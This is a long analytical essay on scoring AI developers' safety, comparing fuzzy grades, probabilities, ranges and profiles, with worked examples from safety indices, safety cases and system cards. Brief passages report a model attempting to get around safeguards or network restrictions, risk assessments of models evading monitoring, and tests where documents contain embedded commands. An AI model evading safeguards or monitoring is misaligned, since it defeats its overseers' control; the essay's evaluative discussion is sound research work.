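Probability logic and fuzzy logic each keep a property of ordinary logic that the other gives up. *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics* (Gaines, 1978) derives both from a common system in which the degree of "A and B" need not depend only on the degrees of A and B. The system becomes probability logic if we add the law that "A or not A" is always true, and fuzzy logic if we add truth-functionality, the rule that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Vague ratings need a scale of degrees, but Fine's and Elkan's arguments suggest that they don't need truth-functionality.

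### Membership as the chance that a speaker uses the word

Some researchers reconcile the two theories by reading a membership degree as the probability that a competent speaker would apply the word to the case. Ellen Hisdal developed such an interpretation in the 1980s, and Baldwin proposed a similar one based on voting. Even if "this developer's testing is strong" is vague, "a randomly chosen reviewer would call this developer's testing strong" is true or false once the reviewer answers, so Lindley's argument applies to it.

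*Fuzzy Set Theory c Probability Theory?* (Maris, 2005) treats a fuzzy set mathematically as an ordinary set with a piece of information missing. In the voting version, that information is how strict the speaker is. If the developer's refusals are strong to degree 0.84, 84 percent of speakers have a standard low enough to call them strong.

This explains why fuzzy logic has several rules for "and". Each rule corresponds to a different relation between speakers' standards for the two indicators. In the developer's fuzzy system, "strong" has a degree of 0.84 for refusals and 0.20 for testing. One rule gives 90 if both are strong and the other gives 30 if either is weak:

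| Speakers' standards for the two indicators | Share who call both strong | Fuzzy rule for "and" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict speakers are strict about both | 0.20 | Minimum | 42 |
| The two standards are unrelated | 0.168 | Product | 40 |
| Those strict about one are lenient about the other | 0.04 | Bounded difference, max(0, a + b − 1) | 32 |

A designer can therefore justify the choice of rule with evidence about reviewers instead of mathematical taste. The minimum would be reasonable if reviewers differ only in how harsh they are, and the last rule might fit a panel split between refusal specialists and testing specialists.

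The interpretation also lets a vague word serve as evidence in Bayes' rule. In 2004, the statisticians Nozer Singpurwalla and Jane Booker treated an expert's membership function as a likelihood, the probability of the evidence given each possible fact. Suppose an auditor says only that the developer's secret weight security is "strong". If her chance of using that word rises steadily from 0 at a rating of 50 to 1 at a rating of 100, and every rating was equally likely beforehand, the expected rating rises from 50 to about 83. The developer's average over all three indicators would then be about 78. The result also depends on prior beliefs, which a membership function alone doesn't include. For someone who had thought low ratings more likely, with the probability falling steadily to 0 at a rating of 100, the expected rating after the auditor's report would be 75.

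Some of the usual fuzzy rules conflict with this reading. Consistent speakers never call the same testing both strong and not strong, so the share who do is 0, but the minimum rule gives 0.20. Maris can reproduce the 0.20 only by giving "strong" and "not strong" separate standards. Then 20 percent of speakers would accept both descriptions and another 20 percent would accept neither. The mathematics is valid, but it doesn't describe people who use "not" in the ordinary way.

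The minimum also cannot hold for every combination at once. If 84 percent of speakers call the refusals strong and 20 percent call both indicators strong, then 64 percent call the refusals strong and the testing not strong, but the minimum rule gives 0.80 for that combination. By contrast, the same share of consistent speakers always accepts each of Elkan's two formulas, because anyone who accepts one must accept the other.

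The probability of using a word also doesn't capture everything people mean by a degree. As with polling, testing that every reviewer considers just barely strong gets a 1, the same as outstanding testing. More words, such as "very strong", would separate the two, but an index would have to collect votes on each of them. It could then directly count the reviewers who call both refusals and testing strong, without using the minimum or the product.

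## How to test a score that has no ground truth

No observation can show whether the invented developer's score should be 76 or 42. A publisher can still check how much the score depends on arbitrary choices, whether it matches reviewers' judgments and rival indices, and whether some of the claims behind it come true. Failing any of these checks is good evidence against the score, though it may pass them all and still measure the wrong thing.

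### Varying the weights, rules and inputs

Sensitivity analysis recalculates a score under many combinations of defensible choices. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend it in their 2008 handbook on composite indicators. One common method is the Sobol analysis that the designers of the care robot framework *ff4ERA* used, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a score Y and an input X_i, the first-order index, or the share of the variance that X_i causes by itself, is:

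S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

The analyst fixes X_i at one value, averages the score over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X_i. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance. The total index, which adds interactions, is:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X_i]) / Var(Y)

Suppose the developer's refusal score stays at 92, its testing score could be anywhere from 50 to 70, and its score for weight security, which it has not disclosed, could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The publisher has not decided whether to use the plain average of the three scores or the minimum, so half of the calculations use each rule. The combined scores then range from 0 to about 87.

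| Input | Values tried | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 0 to 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Aggregation rule | Average or minimum | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Testing rating | 50 to 70 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Learning the security rating would remove about half of the variance on average, while asking more reviewers about testing would hardly reduce the uncertainty. No disclosure can remove the variance that comes from the rule, because the rule is a decision about how far strengths should offset weaknesses. As with the care robot, the indices also depend on the ranges the analyst tries.

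For a ranking, it matters more whether companies change places when the weights or the scoring rule change. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic leads five of the six domains and OpenAI leads risk assessment, where both have a C+. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI could take first place only if risk assessment counted for more than half of the total. Meta's fourth place is less secure. Alibaba would overtake Meta if the weight of current harms rose from one sixth to roughly 40 percent, because the Future of Life Institute gives Alibaba a C- in that domain and Meta a D-. Changing the rule for combining domains has a larger effect. If only a company's worst domain counted, Meta and the five companies below it would all tie with an F.

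### Robust scores can still be wrong

A score is robust if reasonable changes in method leave it roughly the same, and valid if it measures what its publisher says it measures. A safety index that counted the pages in each company's safety documents would be very robust, since it has no weights to vary, but it would not be valid, because a company could raise its score by writing longer documents. A benchmark that mostly measures capability can likewise give stable but invalid safety rankings.

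Counterexamples test validity more directly. A score should fall when the evidence gets much worse, so a case where it doesn't fall reveals a flaw, even if nobody knows how safe the real system is. Graydon and Holloway used this approach on safety cases in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report with a journal version in 2017. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil rely on safety cases, and AI companies have begun to adopt them.

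Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating how confident a reader should be in such an argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs while keeping the original weights and formulas. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found inputs that gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for building plausible variants.

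In one Dempster-Shafer technique, good evidence on most hazards hid bad evidence on another. With fairly good evidence on all 21 hazards, the support for the overall safety claim was 0.801. When the evidence on one hazard became strongly unfavourable, the support fell only to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the other 20 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the support dropped to 0.079.

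One Bayesian technique gave too little weight to whether the list of hazards was complete. Lowering confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 to 0.1 percent reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. Another Bayesian technique recorded the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failures are extremely rare from one whose worst failures are common, even though the expected harm differed by a factor of at least 100,000.

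In another counterexample, one engineer keeps the record of hazards and a second checks it, and both are known to be incompetent. The technique's questions are whether the checker is a different person, whether attendance records exist and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Every answer is yes, because a history of incompetence is also information on competence, so the record gets very high confidence. A safety index has the same weakness wherever an indicator gives credit just because a document exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a system.

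The relabelling problem also affects simple averages. If the invented developer's refusals counted as three indicators, from three similar benchmarks each scoring 92, its average would rise from 76 to 84. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider such examples contrived, because a good argument divides naturally into parts. They add that splitting one test campaign into ten should lower confidence in each part. That is reasonable for test campaigns, but the divisions in a safety index are less natural. Three of the four governance indicators in the AI Safety Index concern whistleblowing, so weighting all four equally would give whistleblowing three quarters of the domain's weight.

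Bloomfield and Rushby mainly reply that analysts should calculate probabilities only after checking that an argument is logically sound and dealing with every serious doubt. An argument whose list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete would fail before anyone calculated its confidence. This prevents the worst results, and a safety index could copy it by withholding a company's score until someone has resolved contradictory evidence. But the important decision is then whether each claim is true enough to proceed, and avoiding known counterexamples doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

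### How much confidence a safety case needs

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies two of Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier methods to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One method multiplies the probabilities that each component of the argument is true. The other adds the probabilities that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1, which gives the Fréchet lower bound. With seven components, both methods require about 99.3 percent confidence in each to reach 95 percent overall. If confidence in each component were 95 percent, overall confidence would be only 70 percent by the first method and 65 percent by the second.

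Some of this difficulty comes from the methods. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because confidence falls as the argument grows, even when some components support the same claim in different ways. Barrett and colleagues also note that separate lines of evidence for one claim might improve the result.

A figure as high as 99.3 percent would be hard to check. If claims of a certain kind are true only 98 percent of the time, there is still a 13 percent chance that 100 independent claims will all turn out true. A developer would need several hundred comparable claims with known outcomes to show that its 99.3 percent was justified. Few such figures exist to check because, according to Feakins and colleagues, the vast majority of analyses in safety cases about AI alignment are qualitative.

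### Agreement between reviewers

If two qualified reviewers read the same evidence and give very different ratings, at least one rating is a poor measure of the company, or the two reviewers mean different things by the scale. Raw agreement can be misleading, however. If two reviewers each fail 80 percent of companies at random, they will agree 68 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

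κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agree on 80 percent of companies, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Outsiders could calculate kappa for the AI Safety Index if the institute published each reviewer's grades without naming the reviewers.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, are more open about their scoring. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, rated twelve companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria. One researcher scored most of the criteria first and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and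 the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This procedure produced the final agreement, so the agreement is not evidence that the scores are repeatable. But they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so another team could score the same documents independently and measure the agreement.

Even one person's ratings can vary. Of the techniques in Graydon and Holloway's review, one had an experimental test, by Cyra and Górski. They asked 31 master's students to rate the strength of arguments on a five-point verbal scale, then to rate some of them again later. The students' first and repeated answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, depending on the type of argument. The technique's predictions differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, which is about as much as the students' own answers varied. This is encouraging, but Cyra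 and Górski used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it, and the students may have judged the arguments badly.

Good agreement is only a minimum requirement. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique that always reported "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable but provide no information.

### Agreement between indices

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance show how far apart professional indices can be. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared ratings from six agencies and sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*, report the main results. Correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and the disagreement had three sources:

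| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies measure the same feature differently | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different features | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies give features different importance | 6% |

Even at the highest correlation, one agency's ratings account for only about half of the variance in another's. If the breakdown is similar for safety indices, a sensitivity analysis that varies only the weights will miss most of the reasons another index would give different results. A better test would also replace some indicators with plausible alternatives, such as another refusal benchmark, and leave others out. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found signs that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its ratings of particular features. If this happens in a safety index, consistently good ratings across domains are weaker evidence than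 they seem.

Cai and colleagues propose checking sustainability ratings against reference data that language models would extract from company reports and human experts would validate in part. This could help with measurement errors by showing whether an agency read the reports correctly, but it could not show whether the reports were true. The researchers would judge the reference data by a trust score that combines qualities such as credibility and reliability using chosen weights, so the trust score itself would need testing.

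The AI Safety Index and the SaferAI ratings have five companies in common:

| Company | SaferAI score | AI Safety Index score | Index grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D |

The overall rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. A random order of five companies would match at least this well about 4 percent of the time. However, the rankings are not independent, which weakens this evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for its safety frameworks domain, although its own reviewers did the grading. Both rankings also rely heavily on what companies publish, so they could both overrate a company that documents its practices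 well but follows them badly.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the different order of Meta and Google DeepMind to scope. They rated only the frameworks, while other ratings also include research and reports on particular models. In the frameworks, Meta made more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind more often left itself discretion. Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead on frameworks alone. Google DeepMind's framework changed between the two assessments, and the reviewers may also have judged similar commitments differently.

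The disagreement may not mean much, because modest changes to SaferAI's weights would change its ranking. Its overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts. Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for somewhat more than a third instead of a quarter, and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if governance counted for less than about 19 percent. SaferAI's top two places are therefore less robust than those in the AI Safety Index. SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a separate team should probably rate G42 again.

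### Checking scores against later events

Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether systems that earned higher confidence later have fewer accidents. For AI companies, this test would take a long time. Suppose an index correctly divides eight companies into four safer ones, each with a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in a year, and four riskier ones, each with a 20 percent chance. If incidents are independent, the riskier group will have more of them in only 44 percent of years. The groups will tie in 40 percent of years, and the safer group will have more in 16 percent, so an accurate index would often look useless or wrong. A company can also respond to a bad score by reducing its incidents, which would make a useful index look inaccurate.

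It is easier to test the separate claims behind a score:

| Claim | What could settle it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses at least 90 percent of harmful requests of a certain kind | A large new sample of prompts | Other kinds of request |
| The testing programme would pass standard S | An audit | Dangers that the standard omits |
| The company will publish safety results with its next model | The release | Whether the results are complete |
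| Nobody will steal the model's weights this year | Discovery of a theft | Thefts that nobody discovers |

The claim about publication is realistic. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. A scoring rule would have heavily penalized anyone who had given a high probability to xAI keeping that commitment.

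One event can't show that a probability was wrong. If experts give the invented developer a 0.40 probability of passing its audit and it fails, the forecast may still have been right. But a group of forecasts can be checked for calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 0.40 happen about 40 percent of the time. If the experts gave 0.40 to each of 50 developers and only ten passed, their forecasts would almost certainly be too high. If the forecasts were correct and the audits independent, ten or fewer developers would pass only about 0.2 percent of the time. One pass in five audits would not be surprising.

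No outcome can show that a membership degree is right or wrong, so researchers can test it only against how other people use the word. If a reviewer calls the developer's testing rigorous to degree 0.6 and most other people answer 0.4, the reviewer uses "rigorous" more generously than most, but this doesn't show whether the developer is safe. If the degree stands for the share of reviewers who would use the word, researchers can calibrate it, but only as a forecast of what reviewers will say.

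Barrett and colleagues checked the calibration of forecasts by a language model. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies estimated probabilities for 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and all already had a yes or no answer. Each copy received a summary of the others' estimates and could revise its own over up to five rounds. The combined forecasts were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters.

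This is weaker support for using such forecasts in safety cases than it seems. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen, by giving every question a probability equal to the overall share of yes answers. A scoring rule would reveal this. The combined forecast also gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed less between rounds, which rewards consistency more than accuracy. Finally, the questions were about general events, such as those in politics or business. Good calibration on these does not establish calibration on the claims the safety case depends on, such as whether a company would take its AI offline within a day of learning that it was unsafe.

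Later events could also help compare fuzzy and probabilistic scoring. Neither Barrett and colleagues nor Stelling and colleagues tested the two on the same evidence about AI developers. To compare them fairly, researchers would give two similar panels of reviewers the same evidence on many developers, ask one panel for fuzzy scores and the other for probabilities, and then commission audits. The developer's 42 and 0.372 are on different scales, so researchers would need a measure that works for both, such as how often each method ranks a developer that passes its audit above one that fails. The test would favour probability if only the forecasters knew the audit standard. It would also show only which score better predicts audit results, and a fuzzy score might still describe partial compliance more usefully.

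## Choosing how to report safety to the public

A publisher must choose how to present its safety findings long before audits or accidents can test them. It can publish a grade, a probability, a range, a word such as "low", or the separate results without a combined score. The choice matters most near a boundary between ratings, where a tiny change in the evidence can change what people read.

### OpenAI and the C+ line

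OpenAI's overall score in the AI Safety Index fell from 2.31 in the edition of December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade fell from C+ to C. On a fuzzy scale, hardly anything happened. Suppose each grade is a triangular fuzzy set that peaks at the grade's own value and reaches 0 at the values of its neighbours. C+ then peaks at 2.3, between C at 2.0 and B- at 2.7, and OpenAI's membership in C+ is:

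December: (2.7 − 2.31) / (2.7 − 2.3) = 0.98

July: (2.28 − 2.0) / (2.3 − 2.0) = 0.93

The membership degree measures how well the label "C+" fits OpenAI's score, and the label fits well in both December and July. A probability could instead measure how likely a much larger panel of similar experts would be to put OpenAI above 2.3. If the score has a standard error of 0.15, that probability was about 53 percent in December and 45 percent in July. Both figures are too close to 50 percent for anyone to be confident that OpenAI is above or below 2.3.

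The true error is unknown because the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. If, for example, four reviewers graded each domain and their grades had a standard deviation of 0.7 (the gap between a C and a B-), the error would be about 0.14. Reviewers who are harsh in one domain are probably harsh in others too, which would make the error larger.

The scorecard marks OpenAI's change with a downward arrow. xAI gets the same arrow, though its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Google DeepMind's score fell from 2.08 to 2.01, more than twice as far as OpenAI's, but it has no arrow because it kept its C. If each edition's score has an independent error of 0.15, the probability that the underlying score fell is about 56 percent for OpenAI and over 99 percent for xAI. The panel also changed between the editions, from eight reviewers to seven, so even a real fall might not reflect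 anything OpenAI did.

Reporting scores to two decimal places implies more precision than such a panel can provide, and the second decimal affects some of the grades. If the institute had rounded the July scores to one decimal place before converting them to letters, Anthropic would have risen from C+ to B- and xAI from F to D-, while OpenAI would have kept its C+.

### What "very low" means in a system card

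Companies often describe risk in words instead. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each model it releases. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers alignment risk, the risk of serious harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic rates this risk "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April.

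The card's section on alignment risk gives no probability for "very low". It refers readers to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which explains how the company reached the rating for Mythos Preview. Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt was to get past monitoring and security. Its example of the size of harm it had in mind was an increase of at least 50 percent in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. This increase is proportional, so it could mean a rise from 2 to 3 percent or from 0.002 to 0.003 percent. The sections on the threat and the method give no figure for how likely such an increase is.

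Anthropic's risk rating has changed several times in 2026, but it has mostly stayed at "very low". For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". For Mythos Preview, it was very low but higher than before. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had listed the risk as "low" while the detailed section listed it as "very low". Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

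Without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell how large any of these steps was. Suppose "very low" covered every risk below 1 in 1,000. The risk could then rise ninetyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 10,000, without changing the label. A further rise to just 11 in 10,000 would change it. OpenAI's grade has the same problem, but its underlying score is public.

A one-word rating also can't show both the level of risk and how confident the company is in it. Anthropic's August report still rated the risk from automated research, the danger that AI speeds up AI development or weapons research too much, as "low". But the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

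Anthropic reports uncertainty where it has data. Its index of general capability gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1, with a 95 percent interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Mythos 5 scores 161.3, and Anthropic calls the two statistically indistinguishable. The intervals come from recalculating the index many times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. A company can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it is fair not to give a similar interval for risk, but it could still state what range of probabilities it means by "very low".

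### How people read words for probability

Psychologists have measured what such words mean to people. In 1986, Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues published experiments in which people saw two spinners, each showing a probability as a coloured area. People judged which spinner a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described better, and by how much. From these answers the researchers calculated a membership function for each word over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The functions also predicted the same people's judgements in a second task, about which of two words better suited a single spinner. The functions varied a lot between people, but each person was fairly consistent.

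Even a firm believer in probability could accept the role of fuzzy sets in these experiments, because a word such as "unlikely" is vague even when the accident it describes is a definite event. Membership functions don't solve the communication problem, though, because a writer and a reader may have quite different functions for the same word.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, tried to solve this by defining "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" as at most 10 percent. In 2009, Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported an experiment in which people read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the intended probabilities. The estimates were too close to 50 percent and varied with people's politics and their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range next to the words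 brought the estimates closer to the official meanings, whatever people's views. A later study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. The panel has not fully adopted this format. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change used the words in the text and explained the ranges in a footnote to the summary.

Other organisations define the same words differently. Under a 2015 directive for American intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. An intelligence analyst would therefore call a 15 percent chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely".

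For AI disasters, even the climate panel's vocabulary is too coarse, since its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 percent. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Stuart Russell asked companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, which he compared to the requirement for nuclear reactors. He said that they instead admit it could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of more than ten million, so "very low (less than 1 in 10,000 per year)" is far more informative than "very low" alone. A company that can't defend any such figure should probably say so, because readers will otherwise guess one.

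The experiments tested words for likelihood, but a risk level usually combines likelihood with severity. A 1-in-1,000 chance of one disaster has the same expected harm as a 1-in-100,000 chance of another that is a hundred times as bad. If the company reports only "low", the public can't tell which of the two it means.

### Grades from MLCommons and levels in the EU Code

A label is clearer if its publisher defines it numerically. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, does this for its safety grades. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, described a trial version with 43,090 test prompts on seven kinds of hazard. They warned against using it to assess real systems and kept the names of the tested models secret. The full benchmark, AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with five grades:

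| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference system combines results from small, openly available models. Suppose the invented developer's model gave an unsafe answer to each of the 40 prompts it did not refuse, a rate of 8 percent. If the reference rate were 5 percent, the model would have 1.6 times as many unsafe responses as the reference and be graded "fair". If the reference rate were 6 percent, it would have 1.3 times as many and be graded "good". "Good" therefore means about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. An unchanged model could also get a lower grade if MLCommons adopted a safer reference.

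Sampling error also affects these ratings. With a reference rate of 5 percent, the line between good and fair is at 7.5 percent, and the results from 500 prompts leave a probability of about 0.3 that the model's true rate is below that line. A rating of "excellent" requires much more testing. Even if a model gave no unsafe answers, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts to be 95 percent confident that its rate was under 0.1 percent.

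The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no common scale for risk. Developers who sign it define their own tiers of systemic risk, mainly by what their models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Developers may express estimates of probability and severity as a word such as "moderate", a matrix that combines words for likelihood and impact, or numerical ranges. This flexibility is sensible while few developers could defend precise figures, but two companies could both report a "moderate" risk and mean different things.

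### The case against a total

Critics of composite scores would publish only the separate results. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) shows that even a single pass-or-fail result can hide the difference between following the rules and achieving the task. The study covers cases where a language model has to work out which text counts as an instruction, for example when a document it is summarising contains a command. In a pilot with 54 responses to 18 test items, 36 responses fully achieved the task and 46 complied with the rules. At least ten therefore followed the rules without fully achieving the task, and a single pass rate would have to count them as either successes or failures.

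Reynolds also had a language model grade the responses. The model agreed with Reynolds's own labels 66.7 to 98.1 percent of the time, depending on what it was judging. But it never matched Reynolds's risk label on a response that Reynolds had labelled risky. Overall agreement was high mainly because most responses were harmless, so the average hid the grader's errors on the cases that mattered most. Because the pilot is small and one person wrote the reference labels, Reynolds says it can't support a ranking of vendors or a universal safety score, but it can still reveal faults in the test.

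The AI Safety Index shows how little a total score may add to separate domain grades. One company clearly beats another if its letter grade is at least as good in all six domains and better in at least one. On the July scorecard, this rule ranks 31 of the 36 possible pairs without any weights, including the order of the top three. The five pairs it leaves open are Meta against Z.ai and Alibaba, and xAI against Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta, for example, beats Z.ai in four domains and ties in one, but does worse on current harms. Which company is better overall depends on how much current harms matter, and the total ranks them by weighting all the domains equally.

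Letter grades are also rounded, so this comparison can miss small differences. Alibaba's letters are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain and better in governance, yet Z.ai ranks higher overall, scoring 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87. The difference must come from the unrounded domain scores, which the scorecard doesn't show.

A total helps the index put pressure on companies' reputations, as the Future of Life Institute intends, because an overall F makes a better headline than six separate grades. Without a total, a company could advertise its best domain and ignore the others, and journalists might add up the grades themselves in different ways. A publisher can reduce these problems by always printing the domain grades with the total and treating near-ties as ties.

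### Four forms and three uses

Fuzzy grades suit practices that reviewers know in detail and that come in degrees, such as the rigour of testing. Probabilities suit defined harms that somebody may have to act on. Ranges suit cases where information is missing, because they show how much the result depends on it. A profile, which lists the separate results without a total, suits readers with different priorities.

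| Form | Comparing companies | Triggering a safety threshold | Informing the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy grades | Good for known practices | Useful if the response can come in degrees | Easy to read, but easy to mistake for probabilities |
| Probabilities of defined harms | Good if all companies face the same question | Best, if evidence supports the figures | Good next to a plain word |
| Ranges | Often leave the order open | Good with a rule for which end counts | Show what is unknown |
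| Profile without a total | Often sufficient | Good if each result has its own limit | Informative, but slow to read |

#### Comparing companies

A ranking is reliable only where the gaps between neighbouring scores are large compared with the error in those scores. If each company's score has an error of 0.15, the probability that Anthropic belongs ahead of OpenAI is about 96 percent, but the probability that Z.ai and Alibaba are in the right order is 52 percent. An index could list Z.ai and Alibaba as tied for fifth. Fuzzy grades would also show that the two are close, but not how likely their order is to be wrong.

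Probabilities of harm can be compared fairly only if they refer to the same event. A developer with a hundred times as many users as another may have a higher probability of causing at least one accident even if its model is safer. An index would have to specify whether it measures accidents per company, per user or per request.

#### Triggering a threshold

Suppose that delaying a release would cost $10 million and prevent an accident that would cost $5 billion. On average, the delay is worth its cost if the probability of the accident is higher than:

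cost of delay / cost of accident = 10 million / 5 billion = 0.002

Readers can't tell from the word "low" whether the probability is above 0.2 percent, and they can't use a fuzzy score of 42 in this calculation. If experts put the probability between 0.05 and 1 percent, the range includes the 0.2 percent threshold, and more evidence could change the decision. If they put it between 1 and 5 percent, they can recommend the delay without agreeing on an exact figure.

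Many thresholds apply to test results instead of probabilities of harm. In two virology tests, Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as a notable capability, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. If the first test has a standard error of 0.02, a model whose true score is exactly 0.80 has an even chance of scoring above the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.767 would catch such a model 95 percent of the time, but would also falsely flag more than half of models whose true score is 0.77. The size of the margin should depend on whether it is worse to miss a capable model or to raise a false alarm.

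The 0.802 figure changed little in practice, because Anthropic already assumed that Opus 5 could help people with basic technical training to produce known biological or chemical weapons. The company concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and applies the protections anyway. In effect, it assumes the dangerous end of the range of possibilities. This is reasonable when the protections are affordable, but would be harder to keep up if they meant cancelling a product.

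Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest starting with cheap tests and adding expensive ones only if the result is unclear or worrying. For the risk that criminals use AI to find software flaws, a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails this easy test is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Passing it is only a weak sign of danger, so the regulator could then require BountyBench or CyberGym, which are more realistic and cost more. This approach works well when the safety score is reported as a range, because testing can stop once the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

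A developer can adjust the strength of its response to a fuzzy grade, for example by monitoring more conversations or admitting fewer new users as a model's membership in "dangerous" rises. But the decision to release the model is still yes or no.

#### Informing the public

A count is easy to understand if readers know what was counted. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored inside the company, or fewer than 100 per million, Opus 5 tried to get around safeguards or network restrictions or to access a service illegitimately. Whether this is reassuring depends on how many responses there were and how serious the attempts were. The figure also can't be converted directly into a probability of catastrophe, which depends on rarer and more harmful actions.

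For the invented developer, a profile could fit into three sentences:

- The model refused 460 of 500 harmful requests in a test.
- Experts think there is about a 40 percent chance that the company's safety testing would pass an audit.
- The company has not disclosed how it protects the model against theft.

This uses a frequency, a probability and a plain statement of ignorance, each where it fits. It contains more information than the average of 76, the fuzzy score of 42 or the probability of 0.372, and people can read it without training. It works less well with 37 indicators and nine companies, because most readers would want a summary. The domain grades could come first, followed by the full list for those who need it.

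### Gaming and auditing

A sharp grade boundary rewards companies just below it for small improvements. OpenAI needs about 0.02 more overall to regain its C+, which is equivalent to 0.12 more in a single domain. If five reviewers graded that domain, two of them raising their grade from a C to a C+ would be enough. The same improvement would not change the grade of a company just above the boundary. Fuzzy grades remove this jump, but companies could still concentrate on the indicators that are easiest to improve.

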